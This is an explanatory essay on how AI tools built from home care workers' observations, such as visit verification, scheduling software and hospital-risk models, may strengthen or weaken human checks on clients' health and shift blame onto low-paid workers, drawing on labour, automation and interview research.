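# How capturing care workers' tacit knowledge for AI reshapes oversight and accountability in home care

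## Home care, its records and what workers know without writing it down

Home care is paid help that lets older and disabled people keep living in their own homes. Home care workers help with washing, dressing, meals, moving about and medicines, and provide company. Their job titles vary by country and employer. American agencies call them home health aides, personal care aides and direct support professionals. *A New Era of Care* (2026), a series of three reports by the National Council on Aging, a US organisation for older people, reports nearly 3.2 million such workers in the United States and median pay of $34,900 a year for home health and personal care aides.

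Home care workers see clients undressed, at the table and on the way to the bathroom, often several times a week, so they may notice an illness developing before a nurse or doctor does. Over the past decade, software has come to log when workers arrive, assign their visits and, in some places, estimate which clients will soon need a hospital. It is still unclear whether these systems make workers better or worse at noticing changes in a client's health, and who is accountable when a record, schedule or prediction is wrong.

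### One visit

On a morning visit, a home care worker might help a woman of 84 who lives alone to wash and dress, make her breakfast, check that she has taken her tablets and leave after 45 minutes. One morning the client is slow to answer, leaves her toast uneaten and leans on the worker's arm when she stands up, which she did not do last week. None of this is an emergency, but the worker remembers that a urinary infection in the spring began the same way, so she rings the office before she drives off. The care coordinator, who assigns visits and takes calls, passes the message to a nurse, who comes that afternoon and tests for infection.

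The human check is a chain in which a person notices a problem, interprets it, escalates it (reports it to someone with the power to act) and gets them to act. It can fail at any step. A worker who has never met the client can't compare how they are today with how they were last week. A worker who does notice a change may put it down to a bad night, or may ring to report it and reach only voicemail. The coordinator may note the call but not pass it on.

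In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2020) for home health aides requires them to report changes in a patient's condition to a registered nurse or another skilled professional. Their training must last at least 75 hours and cover observation and reporting. A sheet from the New York agency VNS Health, *Home Health Aides Observe and Report Changes* (2024), calls aides the "eyes and ears" of the team and lists thirteen things to watch, including skin, breathing, mental status, new pain and "family dynamics". It requires aides to report every change to the supervisor at once. Such a list cannot show what a change in an item like "emotional status" looks like in a particular client.

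Home care relies heavily on what the worker notices because few other people see the client regularly. Under the 2020 edition of the federal rule, a nurse or therapist must visit at least every 14 days if the patient also receives skilled care such as nursing or physiotherapy, and otherwise at least every 60 days. Between those visits, a client with no family nearby may see nobody but the home care worker on a given day. Workers in the Swedish interview study *Homecare workers* described gradual decline as common and said they were often the first to see it because they had regular and sometimes daily contact with clients. They thought they could do little to prevent strokes, heart attacks and sepsis, which come on too suddenly. They wanted to step in early when problems developed more slowly, but described barriers that lay mostly in how their organisations worked and in what they saw as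 dismissive attitudes among primary care staff.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The worker in the example could easily tell the nurse about the toast, but she would find it harder to say why she was sure something was wrong. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this sort of knowledge tacit, and in the 1960s he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." His stock example was that people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to list the features they went by. "She's not herself today" is the same kind of judgment.

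The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), argued that knowledge stays unspoken for different reasons, and he sorted it accordingly.

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have not, because nobody asked, or because they did not realise that others lacked it. One care worker in Finland gave an injection to a smiling old woman who answered with an obscenity. The regular staff explained afterwards that she said it all the time and meant nothing by it. One sentence was enough to pass the knowledge on.
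- Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the body. Collins's case is riding a bicycle; in care it is the feel of a client's weight during a transfer from bed to chair, and the sense that one leg is doing less than it did. An engineer could describe the forces, but the description would not teach anyone's arms.
- Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. A woman with dementia asks for her mother, who died decades ago. Another Finnish worker reckoned that some 15 per cent of nurses would simply tell her so. This worker instead talks with the resident about why she misses her mother. Knowing that this is kind, and when it would be patronising, takes a grasp of grief, families and manners that no rule sets out in advance.

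The three kinds of tacit knowledge differ in how easily they can be turned into data. A better form, or a colleague with time to ask, can bring out relational knowledge. Sensors can measure some of what the body feels. Collins thought in 2010 that machines could not acquire collective knowledge because they do not take part in social life. That claim is less secure now that large language models have picked up a good deal of social convention from text.

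Both Finnish stories come from *The epistemological complexity of ideal care* (Hämäläinen, 2022), which analyses interviews with 25 care workers and nurses in two cities. It identifies four kinds of knowledge. Objective knowledge covers temperatures, urine samples and symptoms. Particular knowledge is knowledge of one person's history and habits, corporeal knowledge comes from reading gesture and posture, and tacit knowledge is what interviewees called a "sixth sense" or "keeping antennas up". The kinds of knowledge workers relied on depended on how well they knew the resident. They began with measurements when the resident was a stranger, but one worker said the posture of the head was enough with a resident they knew.

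These interviewees worked in round-the-clock housing, not home care. Staff there hand over to one another between shifts, and a newcomer can ask a colleague what the swearing means. A home care worker alone with a client has to ring someone or guess. Managers also recruited some of the interviewees, who may not have felt free to refuse. Still, research in care homes points the same way. Six studies in the review *Recognising and responding to acute deterioration in care home residents* reported that staff spotted illness by knowing a resident's normal state, and staff trained in clinical signs still spoke of a "sense of knowing". Many of the British staff interviewed for *Recognition and management of acute functional decline in older people* thought that carers without clinical training were best placed to notice a change, because they spent the most time with residents. Some residents had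 individual warning signs, such as a flushed face or a painful neck, which no general checklist would include.

Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own skill, and people are poor judges of what they miss. Researchers who watched home care staff at work were less impressed. *A competence improvement programme for the systematic observation of frail older patients* describes two cases in which a patient's physical function had changed. One member of staff measured vital signs and the other did not. The researchers concluded that detecting decline had become "random and dependent on the individual". A nurse in the same study said that home care staff act more on their "instincts" than hospital staff do. Workers' observation is therefore a real but uneven safeguard, and its unevenness is the best argument for backing it up with something more regular.

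### Who listens

Hämäläinen's interviewees included eight registered nurses and fourteen practical nurses, who talked about gut feeling as freely as anyone. Doctors rely on it too, yet credentialed staff discount it when it comes from an aide. Gottfried (2022), in *Tacit Knowledge in Low-Status Eldercare Work*, attributes this to status. Medical students pick up tricks of the trade by shadowing doctors on their rounds, as part of training that leads to a licence, and people take the licence as proof of everything they know, including what they never put into words. Aides learn just as much on the job, but they learn it alone, with no formal way to pass it on and no certificate. Senior colleagues treat them as unskilled whatever their experience. Economists, in her account, compound the problem by counting only the parts of care that are easy to quantify, such as bathing, feeding and dressing.

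Her article is an essay, prompted partly by the care of her own mother, who has dementia. Its figures are about pay. In 2021 the median home health or personal care aide earned $14.15 an hour, slightly less than the median cleaner, whose job has no formal educational requirements. That fits her argument about undervaluation, but it does not show how often nurses or doctors dismiss an aide's report. The Swedish workers' complaint about primary care staff is more direct evidence, though it gives only the workers' side.

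Gottfried's first remedy is a digital journal on the worker's phone, with a checklist and space for narrative, which the medical team could read on the patient's web portal. So the idea of capturing what care workers know has come from their advocates as well as from software companies.

Care workers today write down only part of what they know. *Unregulated care providers’ engagement in palliative care to older clients*, a study of workers looking after dying people at home, compared their task lists with their progress notes. On the task list, workers recorded symptom monitoring with only a check mark. The notes held 420 observations, on eating, urine, skin, sores and breathing, and the workers had to judge for themselves what was worth recording. One wrote that a client's shortness of breath was "better than last week". To write that, the worker must have visited the week before or read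 a good note from someone who had. Continuity of care, meaning the same worker or a few workers visiting a client over time, therefore matters for human oversight as well as for the client's comfort.

### The software around the visit

Electronic visit verification, or EVV, is the most widespread of the systems in the United States, because federal law demands it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 obliges states to use EVV for personal care and home health visits that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for. The deadlines were January 2020 for personal care and January 2023 for home health, and the federal page *Electronic Visit Verification* warns of cuts of up to one per cent in federal matching funds for states that fall short. According to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Frequently Asked Questions*, issued in 2018, a system must verify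 six items for each visit:

1. the type of service
2. the person receiving it
3. the date
4. the location
5. the person providing it
6. the times at which it begins and ends

Electronic visit verification (EVV) does not require satellite tracking. A worker can check in and out by telephone from the client's home, and a state need only capture the location at the start and end of the service. States may ask for more information than federal law requires, to control fraud, waste and abuse. None of the six items required by federal law describes how the client is. Interview studies of how EVV changes the work report a good deal of friction.

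Algorithmic scheduling software matches workers to visits and sets their routes and times. Care coordinators have long done this by telephone and from memory, working around sick calls, travel and clients who will accept only one worker. The second report in the National Council on Aging series describes how Honor, a large American home care network, uses AI to match workers to clients by availability, skills and preferences. Honor says that retention and satisfaction have improved, but nobody has published an independent evaluation. The report also warns that a rigid algorithm could ignore a client's wish for a familiar worker. Scheduling affects the human check before a visit begins, because it determines whether the worker knows what the client was like last week.

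The newest systems train AI on visit records. In *Home care aides' observations and machine learning algorithms*, a proof-of-concept study from 2019, aides looking after people aged 75 and over used a smartphone at each visit to fill in a few simple items on how well the client was functioning. The researchers used those records to predict which clients would go to an emergency department within the next 7 or 14 days. A third of the clients went to one during the ten-month study. A model like this produces a risk score, an estimate of how likely a client is to fall, fall ill or go to hospital. The worker still does the noticing, within the limits of the items on the screen, but the model does part of the interpreting. Evaluations with far more clients are needed to show how accurate such predictions are.

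AI tools now exist for most parts of the job. The council's second report maps their uses across 40 responsibilities, 20 belonging to workers and 20 to agencies. One of the workers' responsibilities is observing and reporting changes in a client's condition or behaviour. The benefit listed there is transcription, which would cut paperwork, and the risks are overreliance, missed human observations and transcription errors that lead to the wrong response. The report doesn't show how many agencies have bought these tools, and it found very few rigorous independent evaluations.

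The best recent figure for AI uptake comes from a software vendor. HHAeXchange's *2026 Homecare Insights* (2026) drew on answers from 465 American agencies, and the trade outlet HIT Consultant reports that 57.1 per cent of them were "using, testing, or evaluating" AI. That figure includes agencies that were only evaluating AI, so the share with a working tool must be lower. Scheduling and filling shifts was the most common target, at 37.8 per cent.

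### Oversight of workers and oversight by workers

Oversight in home care can mean oversight of workers or oversight by workers. Oversight of workers checks that the right person arrived at the right house, stayed for the paid time and did the listed tasks. Electronic visit verification (EVV) is oversight of this kind. MACPAC's *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services*, a fact sheet from the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, describes EVV's purpose as confirming that scheduled visits occurred, to reduce fraud and improper payments. In oversight by workers, which includes the human check, workers judge whether the client is safe.

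A complete visit record doesn't show that the client is safe. A worker might clock in and out on time and complete every task, but say nothing about the client's new confusion. All six items in the record would be in order while the client was in danger. Another worker might stay an extra forty minutes to wait for the nurse, then forget to clock out. The client would have had the protection she needed, but the visit record would be faulty. Someone in the office would have to make a manual edit, a correction after the automatic log, which auditors often treat as a warning sign.

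The two do not always conflict. When a worker doesn't turn up, nobody is there to notice anything about the client, and MACPAC notes that EVV can also identify gaps in care. A missed-visit alert that sends a replacement the same morning helps the client directly. The two compete when an agency has time and money for only one, and agencies' spending plans lean towards the first. In the HHAeXchange survey, 63.9 per cent named EVV and compliance as their top technology investment.

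AI trained on visit records blurs the line between assessing clients' needs and checking workers' performance, because one entry can serve both purposes. A note that a client ate little may raise her risk score, but a manager who compares it with the length of the visit may also ask whether the worker allowed enough time for lunch. A worker who expects that question has a reason to leave the note out.

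## Why capturing workers' knowledge might weaken the human check, and why it might not

Managers collected workers' knowledge long before software made it easy, and critics have long warned that this leaves workers worse off. Most of these warnings come from factories, power stations and cockpits, so they need some adapting before they apply to home care. The more hopeful argument, that shared records give workers' knowledge more weight, also began in industry.

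### Who plans the work

Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), based his argument on the work of Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management". Lathe operators in Taylor's day decided from experience how to cut each piece of metal. Taylor counted twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal and the depth and speed of the cut. From 1880 he spent 26 years running between 30,000 and 50,000 tests, then turned the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination. His machinists had to follow instructions based on the slide rule instead of their own judgment.

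Braverman drew three principles from Taylor's writings. Managers first gather what workers know and reduce it to rules. They then move all planning into an office, which Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. Finally, they use their monopoly on this knowledge to dictate each step and the time it should take. Part of the aim was cheaper labour. Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

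In home care, an agency would gather knowledge from workers' notes and give instructions through a timed task list on a phone. An agency that believed its software had captured what workers know about clients would have less reason to pay for experience or to keep sending the same worker. This would lead to deskilling, which is the loss of a skill, or of the chance to use it, when a system takes over part of the work.

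The parallel with Taylor's work is imperfect. Taylor said his hardest task was to hold eleven variables constant while he changed the twelfth, which nobody can do with a client. A worker who writes down that a client has started to limp still knows it. In Braverman's account, the damage comes after the knowledge is gathered, when workers can no longer see the pooled knowledge and must obey instructions drawn from it. So it matters a great deal whether home care workers can read the records they help make, and whether they may depart from the task list when a client seems unwell.

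Taylor also admitted that a worker who finds a quicker method has good reason to keep it from the employer. A home care worker who expects questions about the length of her visit has a similar reason to leave things out of her notes.

### Skills that go unused

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about people who supervise automatic machinery in process plants and cockpits. Designers who distrust operators automate what they can and leave the remaining tasks to the operators. Operators who once ran the plant by hand now mostly watch it, and their skills fade. When a fault occurs, they have to step in with less practice than before, just when the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge warned that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

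Home care workers have one advantage over those operators, because they still wash, lift and talk to the client every day. The skill most at risk is judging what a change in the client means and whether to ring the office. Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out how well it worked. A worker whose notes go to a model, and who never hears whether the client turned out to be ill, gets little practice or feedback. Workers who ring a busy office today may not hear back either, so a system that told them the outcome would be an improvement.

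Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." A care worker who taps "ate well, mood normal" at the end of every visit may likewise not notice what they are recording. To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Home care software might similarly ask workers whether the client has changed before it shows them a risk score.

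*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends the worry to current AI. It describes a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who check AI output produce labels that train the systems that later displace them. A home care worker who dismisses an alert with "she's always tired on Mondays, her daughter visits on Sundays" supplies such a label. The paper also predicts a "Missing Junior Loop", in which automating entry-level work removes the training ground for future experts. This prediction fits home care less well, since no software does the entry-level work of washing and dressing. Both predictions are theoretical. Experiments on people working with AI are a better guide to how much skill they lose.

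### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described how the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

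One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, but chose not to shut the reactor down.

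Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. News reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. For decades, American rules have made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does much of the flying.

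A home care worker could end up in the same position. Suppose a model gives a client a low risk score, the worker has a slight doubt but doesn't report it, and the client goes to hospital that night. The visit record shows that the worker was there and reported nothing, but not who set the alert threshold or that the agency had told staff to trust the score. Accountability means having to explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences, and here it would fall on the worker, who has the least say over the system.

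Elish sets limits on the idea of moral crumple zones. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame rather than the technicians. By the time the press reported the overdoses, investigators had already traced them to the software. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a well-publicised accident, and harm in home care rarely makes the news. Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and she did not oppose automation, which has made flying much safer. Her argument matters for the human check because some workers who expect blame might ring about everything, and others might write only what protects them.

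### AI failure loops

Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, studied three occupations made up mostly of women in the United States: social work, home health care and school teaching. They argue that people overrate AI in these jobs because they underrate the workers. The resulting tools serve workers badly, and when the tools perform poorly, the workers look even less competent.

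| Failure mode | What happens | Main illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise misunderstanding | Developers and managers misjudge what the work requires | All three occupations |
| Managerial over worker needs | The tool serves the organisation's targets first | Home health care |
| Design exclusion | Nobody consults workers, or their views come second | Home health care |
| Inappropriate evaluation | Tests favour the AI and miss what workers do well | Social work |
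| Forced use | Workers cannot refuse the tool | Social work and teaching |
| Unwarranted blame | Workers take the blame for the tool's failings | Teaching |

A nurse told the economist Paul Osterman that when something changes, home health aides "notice but are not taken seriously". Kawakami and colleagues cite a 2022 survey that found only nine studies of technology to support these aides. In seven of them, aides were one of several groups of users, and none of the nine tracked long-term effects on aides. Doctors, who have much more power than aides to refuse tools, have fared better. They could ignore the decision tools that hospitals bought for them, so developers had to find out what doctors wanted.

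The social work case is the closest parallel to a risk score in home care. In one American county, a model scores reports of child maltreatment from 1 to 20. Its developers trained it to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years, but the law required workers to judge immediate danger. The agency expected workers not to disagree with the score "too often", and some feared for their jobs if they did. When one worker sent in feedback, the reply explained why the score was right. A home care model trained to predict hospital visits could clash with workers' judgment in the same way, because a frightened or lonely client may need help even when a hospital visit is unlikely.

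Kawakami and colleagues reviewed published research on occupations in which their own team had worked. Their paper shows how a failure loop can occur, but not how often one occurs. Their home health evidence concerns care robots, shift matching and the shortage of tools for aides, not AI that analyses visit notes, and their example of unwarranted blame comes from schools. The loop is therefore a well-argued prediction for home care.

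### What shared records can add

The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied mills and offices as they adopted computers. In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she argued that information technology differs from older machinery because it does a task and also produces information about it. She called this second effect "informating", and wrote that it makes events and processes "visible, knowable, and shareable in a new way". A paper mill gave its production workers the same cost and price figures as their managers, and the workers used them to make profitable changes.

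In home care, the equivalent is a record that every worker on the team can read. Suppose three workers share a client. One hears a cough on Monday, another finds dinner untouched on Wednesday, and the third finds the client asleep in her chair at noon on Friday. Each worker might reasonably not act on what they noticed, but anyone who saw all three notes together would suspect a chest infection.

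A good record also helps staff who don't know the client. Home care workers in *Occupational Violence Experienced by Care Workers in the Australian Home Care Sector* described working without a briefing or case history as "going in blind". It made them less confident of spotting early signs of distress in people with dementia, such as trembling fists, pacing and a changed tone of voice. In the plants Bainbridge described, operators came in up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process before they took over. A few minutes with last week's notes would give a new home care worker some of the same advantage.

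Writing a concern down can also help a low-status worker get a hearing. Some American nursing homes use a short form called Stop and Watch, on which nursing assistants record an early change in a resident and leave it on the nurse's desk. Senior nurses in *Financial and Work-flow Benefits of Reducing Avoidable Hospitalizations of Nursing Home Residents* thought that the form brought earlier action and saved assistants from having to find several people to report a concern. This is the nurses' impression rather than a measured effect, and in home care the nurse may be across town instead of down the corridor. Still, a dated note is harder to dismiss than a spoken remark. It could also protect the worker from becoming a moral crumple zone, since it would show that she reported the problem days before anyone came.

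A paper logbook on the kitchen table can do most of this. A model could also go through every note on every client each night, which no care coordinator has time to do.

Zuboff did not think informating guaranteed any of these benefits. Andrew Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine* reconstructs her theory as a set of feedback loops. Managers feel threatened when workers can learn as much as managers know, so they restrict access to the information and use it for control. Workers then use the technology to defend themselves, and the data become a less accurate record of what is happening. The outcome depends heavily on what managers choose to do. Zuboff and Braverman therefore agree more than their reputations suggest, because both see the danger in managers keeping the knowledge to themselves.

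### A worked example

The figures in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose a group of clients shows 100 real warning signs over some months. Workers notice 70 of them and escalate 80 per cent of those, so the office hears of 56.

The agency then adds a model that analyses the visit notes. Workers write down 80 per cent of the signs they notice, and the model flags 90 per cent of those, or 72 per cent of all noticed signs. The office now misses a noticed sign only if the worker doesn't escalate it and the model doesn't flag it. If the two failures are unrelated, that happens to 20 per cent × 28 per cent, or 5.6 per cent, of noticed signs. The office hears about the other 94.4 per cent, or 66 signs, which is ten more than before.

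| Situation | Signs noticed | Share workers escalate | Share model flags | Signs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | 70 | 80% | none | 56 |
| Workers and model | 70 | 80% | 72% | 66 |
| Workers lean on the model | 70 | 40% | 72% | 58 |
| Workers lean on it and notice less | 65 | 40% | 72% | 54 |

In the third row, workers ring half as often because they assume the system will pick up what they wrote, and most of the gain disappears. If they also notice fewer signs, the rest is lost once they notice fewer than about 67 in 100. An agency would find it very hard to detect a drop of three signs in a hundred.

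Workers may rely on an AI model even when they are not lazy. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who decides how much to delegate based on how reliable the AI seems. If the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time but the worker believes the figure is 70, the worker can come to rely on it too much. A worker who believes the figure is only 60 does more by hand than is worthwhile. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output over one's own evidence or to miss what it does not flag, are needed to show how large the effect is in practice.

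The example favours the model by assuming that a sign the worker doesn't ring about is as likely to appear in the notes as any other. In reality, a worker will probably write down and ring about an obvious sign, and do neither for a faint one. If the model flagged only signs that the worker would have reported anyway, it would add nothing and the catch would stay at 56. If workers then relied on it, the catch would fall to about 50, which is worse than having no model. The overlap between what the model flags and what workers would report is probably partial.

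A model fed by workers' notes is not an independent check. It cannot flag what nobody noticed or wrote down, so the catch cannot exceed the 70 signs that workers noticed, however accurate the model becomes. With these figures, a model that flagged every written sign would raise the catch only from 66 to 67. Training that helped workers notice 80 signs instead of 70 would raise it to 64 with no model at all. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes a related point about using one AI to verify another. Similar systems make similar mistakes, so their agreement gives false confidence.

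A check that doesn't depend on the worker can help more even if it is much weaker. If a separate method caught 30 per cent of all signs, whether or not a worker had noticed them, it would pick up about 13 of the 44 that the office misses today, bringing the total to 69.

The example leaves out false alarms, which could cancel the benefit in a real office. A coordinator who receives forty flags a day may take longer to answer a worker's call.

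### Signs that nobody has to notice

Some entries in a visit record, such as routine measurements, can reveal a problem that no worker has seen. A worker who weighs a client with heart failure every morning may think nothing of each reading, but a model can detect a rise over several days that suggests fluid is building up. Bainbridge's complaint about people who log numbers without noticing them applies less here, because the model can still use the recorded number. The reading has to be real, though, and a worker in a hurry may copy yesterday's.

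The other kind of warning sign is a pattern across several visits. The cough, the untouched dinner and the midday sleep each appear in a different worker's note, but together they are a warning sign. Similarly, a client may take a few minutes longer to dress each week, which becomes clear only when visits are compared. A model can find such patterns only if workers record ordinary details even when nothing seems wrong, and research on care notes suggests that they leave out many of these details.

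Sensors in the home need no worker at all. *Stakeholder Perspectives on In-home Passive Remote Monitoring to Support Aging in Place* examined one such system in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Clients' families, social workers and officials thought that it helped people stay at home longer. But family caregivers reported no change in the use of health care, and the province had no formal process for measuring the system's effect on clients' health. Sensors may be useful because they do not depend on the worker, but somebody still has to test whether they catch illness.

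### What researchers would have to measure

The competing predictions differ on things that researchers could observe. Settling the matter would take at least these measurements, ideally before and after an agency introduces a system and in comparable agencies without one:

1. How many real changes workers notice. Someone else, such as a nurse who examines clients soon after ordinary visits, would have to establish which changes were there to see.
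2. How many noticed changes workers write down, and why they leave others out.
3. How often workers escalate a concern themselves, and whether they do so less once a model goes through their notes.
4. How many of the model's correct flags concern something no worker had reported, and how many repeat a call the office has already had.
5. How many flags are false alarms, and how long real concerns wait for someone to act.
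6. Whether workers who started after the system arrived notice as much as those who started before it, and how both groups manage when it is switched off.
7. Whether workers can read the pooled record, override a score and learn what happened to the client afterwards.
8. Whom the agency, the family or an investigator holds accountable when a warning goes unheeded, and how much control that person had.

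Measuring the model's accuracy is not enough to answer any of these questions, because a model can predict hospital visits well from last year's notes while the workers who write this year's notes are gradually noticing less.

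## Interview studies: how visit verification changes care work

Researchers who study electronic visit verification (EVV) in daily use have mostly interviewed care workers and their clients. The interviews describe how a rule about logging time changes what workers do in clients' homes. None of the researchers counted how many warning signs workers noticed or reported.

### Whom the researchers interviewed

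Alexandra Mateescu, of the American research institute Data & Society, interviewed people across the United States for a 2021 report, *Electronic Visit Verification*, which shares its title with the federal page. Mateescu developed the argument in *Working against the Clock* (2024), published in the *Journal of Sociology*. Miller, Breslin and Chapman interviewed clients and workers in three states that adopted EVV early for a University of California, San Francisco study, *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers* (2021).

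For *Care in a Time of Austerity* (2016), Hayes and Moore asked home care workers in England about telephone monitoring. *Taking worker productivity to a new level?* (Moore and Hayes, 2017), from the same project, reports on the councils and companies that set the rules. *Experiences of Digital Technology for Home Support Workers* (Salter, Vonk and Fromm, 2023) describes the phone apps that New Zealand agencies use to manage visits.

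| Study | Place | People interviewed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Electronic Visit Verification* | United States | 20 workers and clients, plus advocates and activists | Interviews |
| Miller and colleagues | Ohio, Illinois, Texas | 12 clients, 8 workers | One-hour telephone interviews |
| Hayes and Moore | South-west England, 2014 | 14 workers | Interviews of up to three hours, mostly in workers' homes |
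| Moore and Hayes | South-west England, 2014–15 | 6 council officers, managers of 3 care companies, 2 staff of the software supplier | Interviews, plus a close reading of contracts and sales material |
| Salter and colleagues | New Zealand, 2022 | 16 workers, plus a focus group of 2 | Video interviews |

The way researchers recruited workers affected whom they interviewed. Miller and colleagues recruited through disability networks, unions and home care organisations, and secured only one interview in Texas. Each of their eight workers then had a single client, and several looked after relatives, so few of them faced a full round of visits. Salter and colleagues found most of their workers through a union's closed Facebook group and described the sample as "activist-oriented". One of the three researchers also worked for that union. Hayes and Moore found interviewees through social media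 and local contacts, avoiding employers because they might have punished workers for taking part.

People with a grievance are more likely to answer appeals for interviewees, so these interviews are a poor guide to how often something goes wrong. One client told Miller and colleagues that at least 70 per cent of the workers they knew of were leaving because of pay and EVV, but that can't be used as a national rate. Interviews are much better evidence of how a problem arises. When people in different places describe the same sequence of events, such as a dropped call that leads to a wrong recorded time and then to short pay, the sequence is probably real, however often it happens.

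### The first and last minutes of a visit

Workers in the San Francisco study logged visits by calling a number or opening an app. They entered their ID number, often followed by the client's, and pressed 1 to log in or 2 to log out. When logging out, they also entered a code for the type of service. All personal care shared one code, so the entry would be the same whether the client had eaten well or refused every meal. Some clients also had to sign, or speak so that software could check their voice. One worker's phone sometimes failed to pick up the voice of a client with a speech impairment, so she had to log those visits on a website.

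The English system worked through the client's telephone. Charlotte, one of Hayes and Moore's interviewees, would say hello and then ask to use the landline. She rang a freephone number, entered her code and pressed a key to show whether the visit was starting or ending. The software matched the telephone number to the client and the time to the schedule. In the council's offices, Moore and Hayes watched a screen that showed in real time whether a named worker was in the house, with the cost of the visit in the next column.

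Logging in can delay help that a client needs right away. One client told Miller and colleagues that they had needed help as soon as a worker arrived, but waited so that the worker could log in on time. A late log-in would have affected the log-out too. Interviewees often mentioned this problem with clients who needed the toilet. In New Zealand, a worker called Nawal said she had to log in four times for one client: at home, on setting off, on arrival and on finishing.

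The end of a visit caused similar trouble. One American worker said that when her time ran out partway through a job, she sometimes stopped to log out and then finished it. On a paper timesheet, she would have put four o'clock as her leaving time and stayed until 4:15 to finish cleaning out the refrigerator. The paper record would have been wrong, and she worked the 15 minutes unpaid under either system. Under EVV she could no longer choose when to leave based on the task, and she said that the precision made her client anxious.

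The opening minutes of a visit probably matter most for the human check. A worker typing codes has less attention for how the client looks or crosses the room. This is an inference, though, since none of Miller and colleagues' examples involves a missed symptom.

### Trips outdoors and the geofence

Some EVV apps add a geofence, a boundary on a digital map, usually around the client's home. If the worker clocks in or out with the phone outside the boundary, the app marks the entry as an exception, and somebody has to explain or correct it. One worker with a government-issued phone had to be within 100 feet of a precise spot. Clients told Miller and colleagues that the satellite location sometimes put a visit in the building next door, which could delay the worker's pay by one to three weeks.

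A geofence also affects clients who go out. Miriam Shestack, a Harvard law student who summarised Mateescu's findings, writes that some states flag every location outside the home as non-compliant, while others let workers or clients enter places ahead of time. Clients in the San Francisco study said advance approval worked badly because case managers refused some places and took a long time over others, and because some clients held back requests for fear of asking for too many. Several people in Illinois said the worker had to sign out before leaving the house and sign in again at the destination.

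Shestack retells the case of Rafaela, who has two young children and is paid to care for her mother, Ana. When the day gets difficult, she brings Ana to Rafaela's house. The care is the same, but the app flags the visit because the address is different.

According to Mateescu's 2021 report, the monitoring had a chilling effect on clients' daily lives. People moved through "invisible walls" and reorganised their days around proving that they were not cheating. Shestack also cites a 2020 survey in which clients reported leaving home less often because they feared geofencing restrictions. If clients go out less, the human check may also suffer, because care workers have fewer chances to notice, for example, that a client tires sooner on a walk to the shops than she did last month.

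The location data also raised safety and privacy concerns. One client, whose attacker was still stalking her, had used a post office box as a safe address until EVV required a real one. Another lost a worker who was living in a women's refuge and did not want the app on her phone. Mateescu (2024) argues that monitoring workers also produces detailed data on clients' lives and habits. Several of Miller and colleagues' interviewees did not know whether anyone was tracking them.

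Mateescu found that states had built far more invasive features into visit verification systems than federal law required. An Ohio client told Miller and colleagues that workers and clients objected only to the tracking, not to a system for clocking in.

### Staying when something looks wrong

The English interviews show most clearly how verification can penalise a worker for acting on a concern. If a worker arrives for a half-hour visit, finds the client on the floor and stays an extra hour until help comes, the council's software shows 90 minutes against the 30 commissioned. One of the two councils, which Moore and Hayes call Authority A, investigated when visits ran more than ten per cent over, and paid nothing for extra time that it considered unjustified. If it applied that limit to each visit, a half-hour visit could run only three minutes over before the council investigated.

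Companies could claim for exceptional circumstances, and a fall ought to qualify. But a worker in Authority A said extra time after a fall or illness went unpaid. The council wouldn't pay the agency, so the agency wouldn't pay the workers, who stayed because they felt a duty of care. The worker said this happened "quite often".

The neighbouring council, Authority B, was moving to payment by the minute. The old system rounded visits to the nearest quarter of an hour, so a worker who stayed 23 minutes was paid for 30. The extra pay had made up for some of the unpaid time elsewhere in the day. Hayes and Moore's interviewees counted all their time in uniform as working time, but on a typical day they were paid for only about half of it. Most of the rest went on travel, waiting and visits that overran.

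The rule also applied outside emergencies. One company manager described workers who stayed to chat with a client. The council would not pay for that time, so the manager told them to log out first and stay in their own time. Yet talking to a client is one of the main ways to learn what is normal for them.

One care worker returned to clients later in the day to finish, unpaid, what she had not managed during the logged visit. Other interviewees were unwilling or unable to do this. Hayes and Moore also cite a 2010 survey by Brown and Korczynski, which found that electronic monitoring made home care work more intense but did not reduce the extra effort workers chose to give. The surveyed workers were council employees, whose pay and hours were secure whatever the system recorded.

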